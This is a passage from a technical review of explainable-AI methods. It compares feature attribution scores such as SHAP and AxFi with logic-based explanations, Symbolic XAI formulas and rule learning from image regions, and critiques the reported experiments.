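Feature x1 gets all the credit, as the critics say it should. The new payoff gives a score of zero to irrelevant features and no others. It also works for categories such as "wolf" and "husky", which have no meaningful average, because it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

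The repaired scores always add up to 1, so they no longer contain information about how far the output moved. For example, when both sensors are at 1, each sensor's repaired score is 1/2 for both of the alarms described earlier in the report, whereas the original scores differed between the alarms.

The repaired scores can also take much longer to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a family of logical circuits for which exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently, in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so it cannot be computed in polynomial time for these circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Decision trees are an exception, because relevance is easy to decide for them.

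Létoffé and colleagues describe a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the repaired scores. It draws random orders of the features and fixes the features one by one in each order. A feature's score is the share of orders in which adding it to the fixed features first guarantees the prediction. Political scientists measure voting power the same way, by counting how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

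For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs with known predictions, taken from the training data or from queries to the model. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on eleven datasets, giving both programs the same samples. They tested 50 inputs from each dataset, except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from which they tested 20. They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. They applied it to the top five features and gave the most weight to the highest ranks. Most datasets have two averages because they ranked the SHAP features both by score and by the score's absolute value.

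| Dataset | Model | Average overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.50 and 0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.41 and 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31 and 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.17 and 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
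| conn4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 and 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.19 and 0.20 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.12 and 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil0 | boosted trees | 0.05 and 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | neural network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs. That fits the last few datasets but is too sweeping for the first three, where the overlap is moderate to high. The number of features may explain part of the difference. Iris has only four, so two top-five lists must contain the same features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two methods could highlight the same pen stroke without choosing the same five pixels. nuSHAP did better on run time, finishing faster on six of the eleven datasets and never averaging more than 49 seconds.

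The repaired method can still credit an irrelevant feature if its sample leaves out an input. Suppose that in the two-feature example the sample contains (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), but not (0,1). The only sampled input with x2 = 1 is then the one being explained, so x2 appears to guarantee the output on its own, as does x1. Each feature gets the credit in the order where it comes first, so each scores 1/2, even though x2 is irrelevant.

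This problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Even a large sample covers a tiny fraction of all possible images, so fixing a handful of pixels may leave no other sampled image that matches. Those pixels then pass the check because the sample contains no image that could be a counterexample.

### Giving credit for partial protection

A payoff of 1 or 0 assigns 0 to every insufficient set, even if one set rules out nearly every way of changing the prediction and another rules out none. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose a score, AxFi, that accounts for this difference.

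AxFi starts from the contrastive explanations C₁, …, Cₙ of the prediction. Each set Cₖ gets a weight wₖ, the number of adversarial examples that change exactly those features. Fixing any one feature in Cₖ blocks all of them. The payoff of a set of fixed features is the total weight of the contrastive explanations it blocks, divided by n. Shapley's formula then reduces to something much simpler:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ wₖ / |Cₖ|,

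where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations that contain feature i. Each contrastive explanation shares its weight equally among its members.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has three features. For the input they explain, fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, so the payoff of 1 or 0 gives each feature a score of 1/3. The contrastive explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, which cover one, four and two adversarial examples respectively. AxFi therefore gives feature 1 a score of (1/3)(1/2 + 4/2) = 5/6, feature 2 a score of 1/2 and feature 3 a score of 1. Feature 3 ranks highest because fixing it blocks six of the seven adversarial examples.

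Huang and colleagues also tried a version of AxFi based on the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, and the two versions usually picked very similar top features. AxFi agreed much less with WFFA, an older logic-based score that depends on how often a feature occurs in abductive explanations. On a dataset about prisoners who reoffend, the overlap between AxFi and WFFA varied widely from one person to the next, much like the overlap between AxFi and SHAP. AxFi and WFFA both give zero to irrelevant features and to no others, but they can still disagree a lot about the relevant ones. For one person whom the researchers examined in detail, AxFi, WFFA and SHAP all chose the same top four features, though in different orders.

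AxFi's running time depends heavily on the model. For decision trees, it runs in polynomial time, and in the experiments it was far faster than SHAP. That comparison favored AxFi, because the tree software Huang and colleagues used was incompatible with SHAP's fast method for trees, so they had to use the slower Kernel SHAP. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, AxFi was slower than SHAP, and on a dataset of vehicles it took hundreds of thousands of times as long. AxFi needs every contrastive explanation, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. For models where exact counting was too slow, Huang and colleagues estimated each weight from 5,000 samples, so those scores are approximate.

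### Checking heuristic explanations with logic

Logic can also test an explanation produced by another method. This takes less work than computing the repaired scores, because the reasoner only has to examine the features in that explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva set out the approach in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), applying it to explanations from LIME and from Anchors, a later tool by LIME's inventors that produces IF–THEN rules. A feature attribution such as LIME's offers no guarantee, so its most important features have to be treated as a rule before logic can check them.

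A small decision tree from Marques-Silva's 2026 talk has four yes/no features. If x1 is 1, the output equals x3. If x1 is 0, the output is 1 when x2 is 1, and otherwise equals x4. For the input (0,0,1,1), the tree checks x1, x2 and x4 and outputs 1. The abductive explanations are {x1, x4} and {x3, x4}, so x2 is irrelevant although the tree checks it, and x3 is relevant although the tree does not.

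Suppose a heuristic method reports that x4 = 1 explains the output. An automated reasoner looks for an input with x4 = 1 and output 0, and finds one with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0. So x4 = 1 does not guarantee the output, and adding either x1 or x3 to the explanation would fix it. Suppose instead that the method reports x1, x2 and x4. The reasoner finds no counterexample, so the explanation is valid, but it would still be valid without x2.

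*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that, in the vast majority of cases, the feature sets found by methods that ignore a model's internal workings do not guarantee the prediction. Users may therefore overlook a feature that matters. The result is less damning for Anchors, which looks for rules that hold with high probability, so a single counterexample does not refute them. It still matters for users who read the IF–THEN rules literally, as the wording encourages them to do.

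### Using scores to guide a proof

Attribution and logic can also work together from the start. The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to begin with all the features, which certainly guarantee the prediction, and try to remove them one at a time:

1. Take the next feature and release it, so that it can have any value.
2. Ask the reasoner whether the remaining fixed features still guarantee the prediction.
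3. If they do, leave the feature out for good. If the reasoner finds a counterexample, put the feature back.
4. Continue until every feature has had a turn.

One pass over the features is enough to find an explanation, because a feature that is needed when many others are fixed is still needed when fewer are fixed. The pass takes one check per feature, even though the number of possible sets doubles with every feature added.

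The explanation depends on the order in which features are checked. In the four-feature tree, starting with x3 leads to {x1, x4}. Exact SHAP scores can also set the order. With all inputs equally likely, the scores for (0,0,1,1) are 1/24 for x1, −1/12 for x2, 1/8 for x3 and 7/24 for x4. Checking features from the smallest absolute value to the largest, the procedure removes x1 and x2 and has to keep x3 and x4, so the guaranteed explanation consists of the two features with the highest scores.

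These scores have the fault that Marques-Silva and his colleagues object to, since the irrelevant x2 scores higher than the relevant x1. The explanation's guarantee still holds, because the scores only set the order in which the reasoner tries to remove features, and the reasoner checks that each removal is safe. A poor order can make the explanation longer or less useful.

VeriX, a method that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, applies this idea to neural networks that classify images. It measures how much the network's output changes when each pixel changes, and orders the pixels from least to most sensitive. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then checks in that order whether each pixel can be released. This order tends to give smaller explanations than a random one, because the verifier can release many unimportant pixels before it reaches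 one it must keep.

VeriX gives a narrower guarantee than an ordinary abductive explanation because it allows the released pixels to vary only within a set distance of their original values. Its explanation for a handwritten 7 shows which pixels must stay fixed to keep the prediction under small disturbances, but not that those pixels would lead the network to predict a 7 whatever the rest of the image contained. A larger distance gives a stronger guarantee, but generally requires fixing more pixels and makes the proofs harder.

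An MNIST image needs 784 checks if the verifier handles each pixel separately, and each check is a proof about the whole network. A later version, VeriX+, saves time by trying to release groups of pixels together. If the verifier finds no counterexample for a group, one proof replaces many. If it finds a counterexample, the program splits the group and tries again.

The difficulty of a single proof still depends on the type of model. Besides decision trees and random forests, Marques-Silva's talk lists naive Bayes classifiers, decision lists and boosted trees as practical by 2022. Even for boosted trees, the AxFi experiments show that finding every explanation is much harder than finding one. A user who needs a guarantee for one decision can stop after a single pass through the features, and using an attribution method to choose where that pass begins takes little computation.

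## Assigning relevance to logical formulas instead of single features

The AND and OR alarms showed that a user can't tell from one number per feature whether two features work together or can replace each other. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) looked for the same loss of information in trained neural networks. They used artificial datasets whose labels follow known logical rules, so they could compare each attribution with the rule behind the label.

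### Testing saliency maps on known logic

In each dataset, groups of features feed into AND, OR or XOR gates, and a final gate combines their results into a true or false label. XOR here means that exactly one feature is true. Some extra features don't affect the label, and a sound attribution should rank them below the features that do.

Schwenke and Atzmueller built 21 datasets by combining three choices of final gate with seven arrangements of the first layer. The simplest mixed arrangement has one gate of each kind with two features each, plus two irrelevant features, for a total of eight features and 256 possible inputs. With four possible values per feature instead of two, the number of inputs rises to 65,536, as they explain in their earlier paper, *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024). In both papers, they generate every possible input.

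The networks were small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. Schwenke and Atzmueller applied 14 attribution methods, some of which work with only one of the two types. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained for the tests. The results below come from the about 75% of original networks that reached 100% accuracy.

Schwenke and Atzmueller mainly measure how often a method scores a feature needed for the label below at least one irrelevant feature. Integrated gradients did best, making this mistake on 26% of inputs, averaged over the two classes. Kernel SHAP made it on 45%, and the worst method, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, on 53%. These rates are better than chance. If the label depended on one feature, random scores would put it below at least one of two irrelevant features two-thirds of the time.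 But the task was easy, and they treated negative scores in whichever of three ways gave each method its best result. All the methods had trouble with XOR gates.

The comparison has a weakness, which Schwenke and Atzmueller partly acknowledge. They know the logic that determines the label, but not how the network computes its output. A network can classify every input correctly while its numerical output still changes slightly with an irrelevant feature, and a faithful map would show that change. Some of the errors may therefore accurately show how the network behaves, though they are still errors for a viewer who uses the map to work out the rule.

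In a second test, Schwenke and Atzmueller examined where the information in the maps is located. For each input, they hid every feature that scored no higher than the best-scoring irrelevant one. They then trained a new network on the remaining values and compared its accuracy with what truth tables could derive from the same values. The new networks were 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the truth tables, depending on the method. Part of this gap comes from informed guessing, since an AND gate with several hidden features is probably false. Accounting for these probabilities reduces the gap to between 4 and 21 points.

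Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute much of the gap to which features are hidden. If a method tends to hide a certain feature only when the label is false, a network can learn to predict the label from that feature's absence. The map then contains information about the class, but not in the high scores, where a viewer would look for it.

### Scores for pairs of features

A first-order attribution scores single features, and a second-order attribution scores pairs of features. To compare them, Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged each method's scores over many inputs to make a table for each class, with an entry for each value of each feature in the first-order case and for each pair of values in the second-order case. They then classified inputs by adding up the matching entries and counted how often the result matched the network's prediction.

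| Method | Needed feature ranked too low | Agreement, single features | Agreement, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 50.1% | 63.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 49.5% | 58.7% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.2% | 51.1% | 67.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 67.0% | 74.6% |
| Attention weights | 48.1% | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| SHAP-IQ | 51.9% | 52.9% | 60.5% |

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer that control how much each part of the input draws on the others. SHAP-IQ extends SHAP to estimate interactions between features.

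Using pairs raised agreement for all 14 methods, with gains from under 0.1 to 16.5 percentage points. Even the best result, 76.5%, is modest when there are only two classes. The improvement is also weaker evidence for interaction scores than it seems, because only four of the methods produce scores for pairs. For the others, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single-feature scores into a grid. Kernel SHAP is one of these, so its gain came from recording which values occur together rather than from measuring interactions. SHAP-IQ, which does measure interactions, did worse than Kernel SHAP.

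Pairs of features aren't always enough either. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that a simple explanation of an XOR gate with n features needs scores for groups of n. They expect such gates to be rare in photographs and text, where a class usually consists of combinations of parts, each with several acceptable forms. That might explain why ordinary attributions are often useful, but Schwenke and Atzmueller did not experiment on photographs or text.

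### Splitting a prediction into terms

Game theory has an exact way to measure what a group contributes beyond its smaller groups. The Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi described in 1963, starts with the value of the group and subtracts everything already credited to smaller groups inside it. In the notation of the SHAP payoff, where v(S) is the expected output when the features in S are fixed, the term for S is

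μ(S) = v(S) − Σ μ(T),

where the sum runs over every smaller set T inside S, including the empty set. The term for the empty set is the starting value v(∅). Together, the terms for all the sets add up to the model's output.

For the two alarms, with both sensors at 1, the terms are as follows.

| Set of sensors | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 1/4 | 1/4 |
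| {1,2} | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The single-sensor terms are identical, but the joint terms have opposite signs. In the AND alarm, the sensors contribute more together than separately. In the OR alarm, the second sensor contributes nothing once the first is known, so the negative term removes what the single terms count twice.

SHAP scores discard this information. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide each term equally among the members of its set. Each sensor of the AND alarm therefore gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and each sensor of the OR alarm gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, which match the scores calculated earlier. After this division, a user can't tell how much of a score came from the joint term.

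The terms also distinguish the two three-sensor alarms that had the same SHAP scores and starting values. For the alarm that needs at least two sensors at 1, the term for each single sensor is 1/4, the term for each pair is 0, and the term for all three is −1/4. For the alarm that needs an odd number of sensors at 1, the only nonzero term besides the starting value is the term for all three sensors, which is 1/2. Dividing each term equally among its sensors gives every sensor a total of 1/6 in both alarms.

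The same calculation shows how the decisive feature in Létoffé and colleagues' example got a SHAP score of zero. Its own term is a, and its joint term with the irrelevant feature is −2a. SHAP gives the decisive feature half of the joint term, −a, which cancels its own term. Someone who saw the separate terms would at least know that the feature had an effect despite its score of zero.

### From terms to formulas

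A long list of terms is hard to read. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic XAI*, turn the terms into scores for logical formulas such as "x1 AND NOT x2". Their framework, Symbolic XAI, works in three steps:

1. Split the prediction into terms for subsets of features.
2. For each subset, check whether the formula is true when the features in that subset are present and all others are absent.
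3. Add up the terms for the subsets that make the formula true. The total is the formula's relevance.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that AND and NOT are enough to define the relevance of every formula, because the other connectives can be rewritten using these two. For example, "x1 OR x2" is equivalent to "NOT (NOT x1 AND NOT x2)".

With both sensors at 1, some formulas have these relevances:

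| Formula | Sets that make it true | AND alarm | OR alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | {1,2} | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| x1 AND NOT x2 | {1} | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| exactly one of x1 and x2 | {1}, {2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 | {1}, {2}, {1,2} | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In this calculation, "NOT x2" means that sensor 2 is absent, so its reading is unknown rather than 0. If "NOT x2" meant a reading of 0, the AND alarm would stay silent whenever "x1 AND NOT x2" was true, and the formula's positive relevance would make no sense.

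*Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the project, illustrates absence with the phrase "not very good". A network has predicted that the phrase is negative. The formula "not AND good" has positive relevance because the two words together support that prediction. "NOT not AND good", which means "good" in the absence of "not", has negative relevance because "good" on its own is evidence of a positive opinion.

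An ordinary attribution has to merge these two effects into one score for "good". Suppose, ignoring the word "very", that "good" alone has a term of −0.6 and the pair has a term of +1.2. The SHAP score of "good" would be −0.6 + 1.2/2 = 0, and a heat map would leave the word blank even though it affects the output both alone and as part of the pair.

### Where the terms come from

The terms can be computed by perturbation, as the alarm terms were. A program hides some of the features, runs the model on the rest, and repeats this for the other subsets. This works with any model, but the result depends on what replaces the hidden features. The alarm calculations averaged over both possible readings of a hidden sensor. If hiding a sensor set it to 0 instead, the AND alarm would lose its single-sensor terms and have only a joint term of 1, while the OR alarm would have two single-sensor terms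 of 1 and a joint term of −1. In this example, the joint terms would keep their signs.

Schnake and colleagues can also obtain the terms with an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. They start with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. The standard method gives each node one relevance score. The extension, GNN-LRP, scores each walk, the sequence of nodes through which information passed from layer to layer.

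Suppose a network with one such step receives a carbon atom C linked to an oxygen atom O. Of the four possible walks, C to C gives the term for {C}, O to O gives the term for {O}, and C to O and O to C together give the term for {C, O}. In larger graphs, the program can add up all the walks that stay inside a chosen set of nodes S and use the total as v(S). The subtraction formula then leaves the walks that visit every node in S. A transformer can also be treated as a graph, with words or image patches as its nodes.

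Propagation avoids a problem with perturbation, since the network never has to process a sentence with missing words. But the terms now depend on the rule for distributing relevance from layer to layer. Perturbation uses only the network's outputs, while propagation uses its internal activity but interprets it through a rule that researchers chose. BIFOLD contrasts Symbolic XAI with surrogate rules that only mimic a network, but its description of the formulas as a direct reflection of the network's internal workings is too strong for either version.

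### Trying the method on text, images and molecules

Schnake and colleagues applied Symbolic XAI to language, vision and quantum chemistry. In language, the features are words, and formulas can capture relationships like the one among the words in "not very good". In vision, the features are image regions, and a formula can express that two regions matter only together. In chemistry, the features are atoms, and a formula can separate the contribution of a group of atoms from those of the individual atoms.

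According to BIFOLD, the tests showed that AI systems often learn reliable rules without being trained to follow them. The sentiment example fits that conclusion, since the formulas match how negation works in English. But this match doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Schwenke and Atzmueller warn about this kind of confirmation bias, in which people accept an attribution because it highlights what they expected.

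How to check a formula depends on how its terms were computed. With propagation, deleting "not" and rerunning the network is an independent test, because the method never used the output for the shortened sentence. If "good" alone doesn't push the output towards a positive opinion, the formula is misleading. With perturbation, the same test is much weaker evidence, because the terms were computed from that output. The full set of terms reproduces the model's output for every subset exactly, even if the model is poor or the terms can't be interpreted. An independent test would have to use new sentences with the same construction. Such checks are practical for a handful of sentences, but Stan and colleagues list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as one of the field's open problems.

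### Choosing the formulas

Symbolic XAI also searches automatically for the formulas that best summarise a prediction, so users don't have to think of them. The search can't simply pick the formula with the highest relevance, as the alarm table shows. For the AND alarm, "x1 OR x2" has a relevance of 3/4 and "x1 AND x2" has only 1/4. A formula that is always true would have an even higher relevance, because it selects every term and gets the whole output. For the OR alarm, "exactly one of x1 and x2" has a higher relevance than "x1 OR x2", although the alarm also sounds when both sensors read 1.

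A formula's relevance is a sum over the terms it selects, so it grows as the formula takes in more positive terms. It measures how much of the prediction those terms account for. A good summary also has to leave out terms that are close to zero or have the opposite sign, and be short enough to read. Even then, the pattern that the formula describes among the terms may differ from the rule that the model computes.

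*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) instead includes OR terms from the start. Its explanation is a surrogate model that adds up AND effects and OR effects. An AND effect is active when every feature in its set is visible, and an OR effect is active when at least one is. A fitting procedure searches for a small number of effects whose sum matches the network's output, within a stated tolerance, on every masked version of the input.

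This suits the OR alarm. Besides the starting value of 3/4, a single OR effect of 1/4 reproduces all the outputs, whereas the Harsanyi explanation needs two positive terms and a negative one. The AND alarm has more than one solution when hidden sensors are averaged. Three AND effects of 1/4, one for each sensor and one for the pair, reproduce its outputs, and so do an OR effect of 1/4 and an AND effect of 1/2. The fitting procedure favours solutions whose effects have a small total size, but here both totals are 3/4. Two different logical explanations can therefore fit the same network equally well on every masked version of the input.

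### The number of subsets and the choice of features

A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576, and a photograph divided into 100 patches has more than any computer could run through a network. The number of formulas grows even faster. Four features allow 65,536 formulas that differ in which subsets make them true, and five allow more than four billion. A search can therefore cover only certain kinds of formula, such as conjunctions of a few features.

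Ignoring large subsets reduces computation but can remove the whole explanation. In the alarm that sounds for an odd number of sensors, the terms for single sensors and pairs are all zero, so a program that stopped at pairs would find no effect from any sensor. Grouping features also reduces computation, without the risk of missing a large subset. For example, 20 words might form five phrases, which have only 32 subsets. However, the program can then no longer find a relationship between two words in the same phrase.

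The user makes part of the explanation by choosing the features. Words and atoms have names that people understand, but image patches don't. "Patch 12 AND patch 31" is a symbolic explanation, but the viewer still has to work out what the network responded to in those patches, as with a saliency map.

### High relevance without a guarantee

A formula's relevance does not show whether the formula guarantees the prediction, though readers may expect it to because a formula looks like a rule. In the OR alarm, either sensor on its own guarantees the result, but the formula "x1" has a relevance of 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, because it selects the terms for {1} and {1,2}. The relevance of a single feature is the amount by which the output falls when only that feature is hidden, and hiding one sensor of an OR alarm makes no difference as long as the other is known to read 1.

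A formula that guarantees a result can even have negative relevance. If an alarm sounds when at least two of three sensors read 1, then "x1 AND x2" is enough to trigger it. This formula selects the pair's term, which is 0, and the term for all three sensors, which is −1/4, so its relevance is negative. A user searching for formulas with high positive relevance would discard it.

A formula's high relevance for one input also does not guarantee anything about other inputs. The formula "not AND good" explains one phrase, but both words can also appear in praise, such as "not only good but brilliant". Symbolic XAI shares this limit with SHAP and LIME, which *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises for lacking strict guarantees.

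If v were the previous section's payoff, which is 1 when a set of features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, every abductive explanation would have a term of 1, because all its smaller subsets have a payoff of 0. Any set that contains no abductive explanation would have a term of 0. For the alarm that needs two sensors out of three, each pair gets 1, and the full set gets 1 − 3 = −2 to correct for counting the same guarantee three times. A program could read the sufficient conditions from the smallest sets with non-zero terms. But computing each value of v would require a proof covering every possible input, whereas the expected output requires only an average.

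## Learning rules from the image regions and neurons that a post-hoc method finds

A formula such as "patch 12 AND patch 31" leaves out what the patches contain and how they are arranged, which can matter just as much. A normal face and a jumbled one can have the same eyes, nose and mouth, and a heat map that marks these parts doesn't show that the nose has to be above the mouth. *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024) gives a medical example in which highlighting a fracture is not enough, because the treatment depends on where in the bone it is. A fracture in the middle of the thigh bone may mean a cast and a few months' rest, while one in the neck of the bone may require a prosthesis.

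A group at the University of Bamberg, including Johannes Rabold and Ute Schmid, uses post-hoc methods to find the important parts of an image and inductive logic programming to learn logical rules about how those parts fit together. Given background facts B and a set of positive and negative examples, inductive logic programming looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. The rules can include relations between objects, such as "a picture shows a stack if it contains two blocks and one is on the other".

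### Swapping regions to find out whether their positions matter

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, describe LIME-Aleph, which combines LIME with a rule learner named Aleph. In a 2018 version, people had to define the visual concepts in advance. The 2019 version extracts them from the image and explains one classification at a time:

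1. LIME scores the regions of the image, here the cells of a regular grid, and the program keeps the k regions that most favour the class.
2. The program labels each region with attributes, such as its colour, and records spatial relations between the regions, such as "left of" or "directly on".
3. For each recorded relation, the program swaps the two regions in the image, updates the list of relations and runs the classifier on the altered picture.
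4. If the classifier's score for the class reaches a threshold, the altered picture becomes a positive example. Otherwise it becomes a negative one. The original picture is always a positive example.
5. Aleph learns rules from these examples.

The third step is the main addition to LIME: LIME-Aleph moves image regions to test whether their positions matter. LIME only hides regions, which shows whether their contents matter.

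To learn a rule, Aleph picks a positive example and writes the most specific rule that describes it. It then drops conditions, looking for a more general rule that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. It sets aside the examples the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest.

Rabold and colleagues tested LIME-Aleph on computer-generated pictures of coloured squares on a red background, using small neural networks they had trained on 7,000 pictures per concept. In one test, a picture belonged to the class if a green square was to the left of a blue one. With k set to 3, LIME-Aleph kept three regions and produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the rule the researchers had used to make the pictures, and the rule fitted all seven examples.

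The other test used towers of three squares. The bottom square had to be blue, with a cyan and a green square above it in either order. LIME would highlight the same three cells in both kinds of tower, which would not show that blue has to be at the bottom or that the other two squares can be swapped. With k set to 3, Aleph's rule required only that a cyan square be directly on top of another square. It classified 9 of the 11 examples correctly.

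We would expect these numbers if the original tower was blue, cyan and green from bottom to top. Two touching squares have four recorded relations (above, below, directly on and directly under), while the top and bottom squares have two (above and below). The program therefore makes ten swaps, many of which produce the same picture.

| Order from bottom to top | Number of examples | Tower? | Fits the rule? |
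|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green (original) | 1 | yes | yes |
| blue, green, cyan | 4 | yes | yes |
| cyan, blue, green | 4 | no | no |
| green, cyan, blue | 2 | no | yes |

The rule misclassifies only the last order, which accounts for two of the 11 examples. With k set to 4, Aleph instead learned that a cyan square has to be above a blue one. That rule correctly rejects the last order but would accept green, blue and cyan from bottom to top, which is not a tower. Aleph had no counterexample with that order because no single swap turns the original into it.

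Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that both tower rules are too general. The agreement rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three regions allow only three different swaps, so when k is 3, each set of examples contains at most four distinct pictures. The researchers also measured agreement on the same examples Aleph learned from. The swaps still provide direct evidence about the classifier. If exchanging two squares changes its answer, their positions affect that answer, whatever rule Aleph learns.

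### Rules for faces with their parts in place

A rule from LIME-Aleph describes a classifier's behaviour around one picture. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) looked for rules that describe a network's decisions on a whole set of images. They made collages of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their usual places or mixed up. They trained three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two kinds of collage apart. All three were more than 99% accurate.

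They found the parts with simple detectors instead of LIME. They trained the detectors on the networks' internal activity, using pictures in which the eyes, noses and mouths were already marked. The detectors were imprecise, and some scored below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the marked areas. But the rule learner needed only the rough position of each part.

For each network, Aleph learned from 100 pictures, 50 from each predicted class. Rabold and colleagues wanted the rules to reflect the boundary between the classes, so they chose the pictures with confidence scores closest to 0.5, where the network was least certain. But the 100 included pictures with scores of 0 and 1, so borderline cases must have been scarce.

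They then compared each rule with its network's predictions on 1,998 test pictures, which apparently included the 100 used for learning.

| Network | Learned conditions for a proper face | Agreement | Pictures in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | The nose is above the mouth, and another part is above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | The same | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | Another part is above both the nose and the mouth, and to the left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |

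The unnamed part has to be an eye, because the pictures contain no other parts. The rule for VGG16 doesn't mention the second eye, but this doesn't matter if the four parts always fill the same four places. The rule puts one part above the nose and the mouth below it, so the nose has to be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the two upper places for the eyes.

### What near-perfect agreement can show

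High agreement doesn't show that a network compares the positions of the parts. A network could instead check separately for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth at the bottom. With four parts in four fixed places, it would give the same answers as a network that did compare positions, and the rule from VGG16 would match both networks perfectly.

The main objection to rules learned from a model's outputs is that they form a surrogate model, which can produce the same outputs as the original in a different way. The objection is especially serious when the network is almost always right. If a network and a rule each match the correct labels on at least 99% of the pictures, they must match each other on at least 98%. A rule learned from the correct labels alone, without running the network, could therefore match the network nearly as well as a rule learned from its outputs.

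For the same reason, the different rule for AlexNet isn't good evidence that AlexNet works differently from VGG16. Both rules pick out proper faces in this dataset, so each would probably match both networks closely.

Testing the rule on new pictures answers only part of the objection. It would show that Aleph had not just memorised the 100 pictures it learned from. But new collages made in the same way would have their parts in the same places, so they couldn't distinguish a network that compares positions from one that checks fixed locations. A better test would be to move all four parts slightly to one side, which would change their locations but keep their arrangement. If the network then rejected a proper face, the rule would have left out something the network depends on.

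Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid acknowledge that the rules may also be unfaithful because the concepts they chose (eyes, noses and mouths) may not match the features that the networks use. They suggest giving Aleph a much larger set of concepts, since it is good at discarding irrelevant ones, or using concepts that an automatic method discovers inside the network. People may find the discovered concepts harder to understand.

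### CoReX: switching off the parts of the network that the rules refer to

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, a method that takes concepts from the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each filter in that layer responds to a learned pattern, and CoReX treats each filter as a concept.

CoReX locates a concept in an image with a modified form of layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every filter but one to zero, then continues back to the pixels to produce a heat map for that filter. It keeps the filters with enough relevance, outlines each one's region and records how the regions relate to each other. Aleph then learns rules from these facts.

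The filters have no names, but a person can name one by looking at the images in which it was most relevant. In Finzel and colleagues' example, a picture shows a teapot rather than a vase if it has a spout to the right of a handle. They point out that this rule holds only for teapots that face right, so other teapots need other rules.

CoReX agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of images. Finzel and colleagues apparently measured this on the same images that Aleph had learned from. Aleph can also store an example as an exception when it finds no rule for that example, so some of this agreement could come from memorisation.

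In their other test, they first switched off all the network filters that had too little relevance to be included in Aleph's background knowledge, then also those that appeared in the learned rules. If the network depends on the concepts in the rules, its performance should drop at the second stage. The table gives the network's F1 score at each stage. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

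| Images | Rule agrees with network | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper or jumbled faces, training | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Proper or jumbled faces, test | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women or men, test | 99.8% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue, test | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

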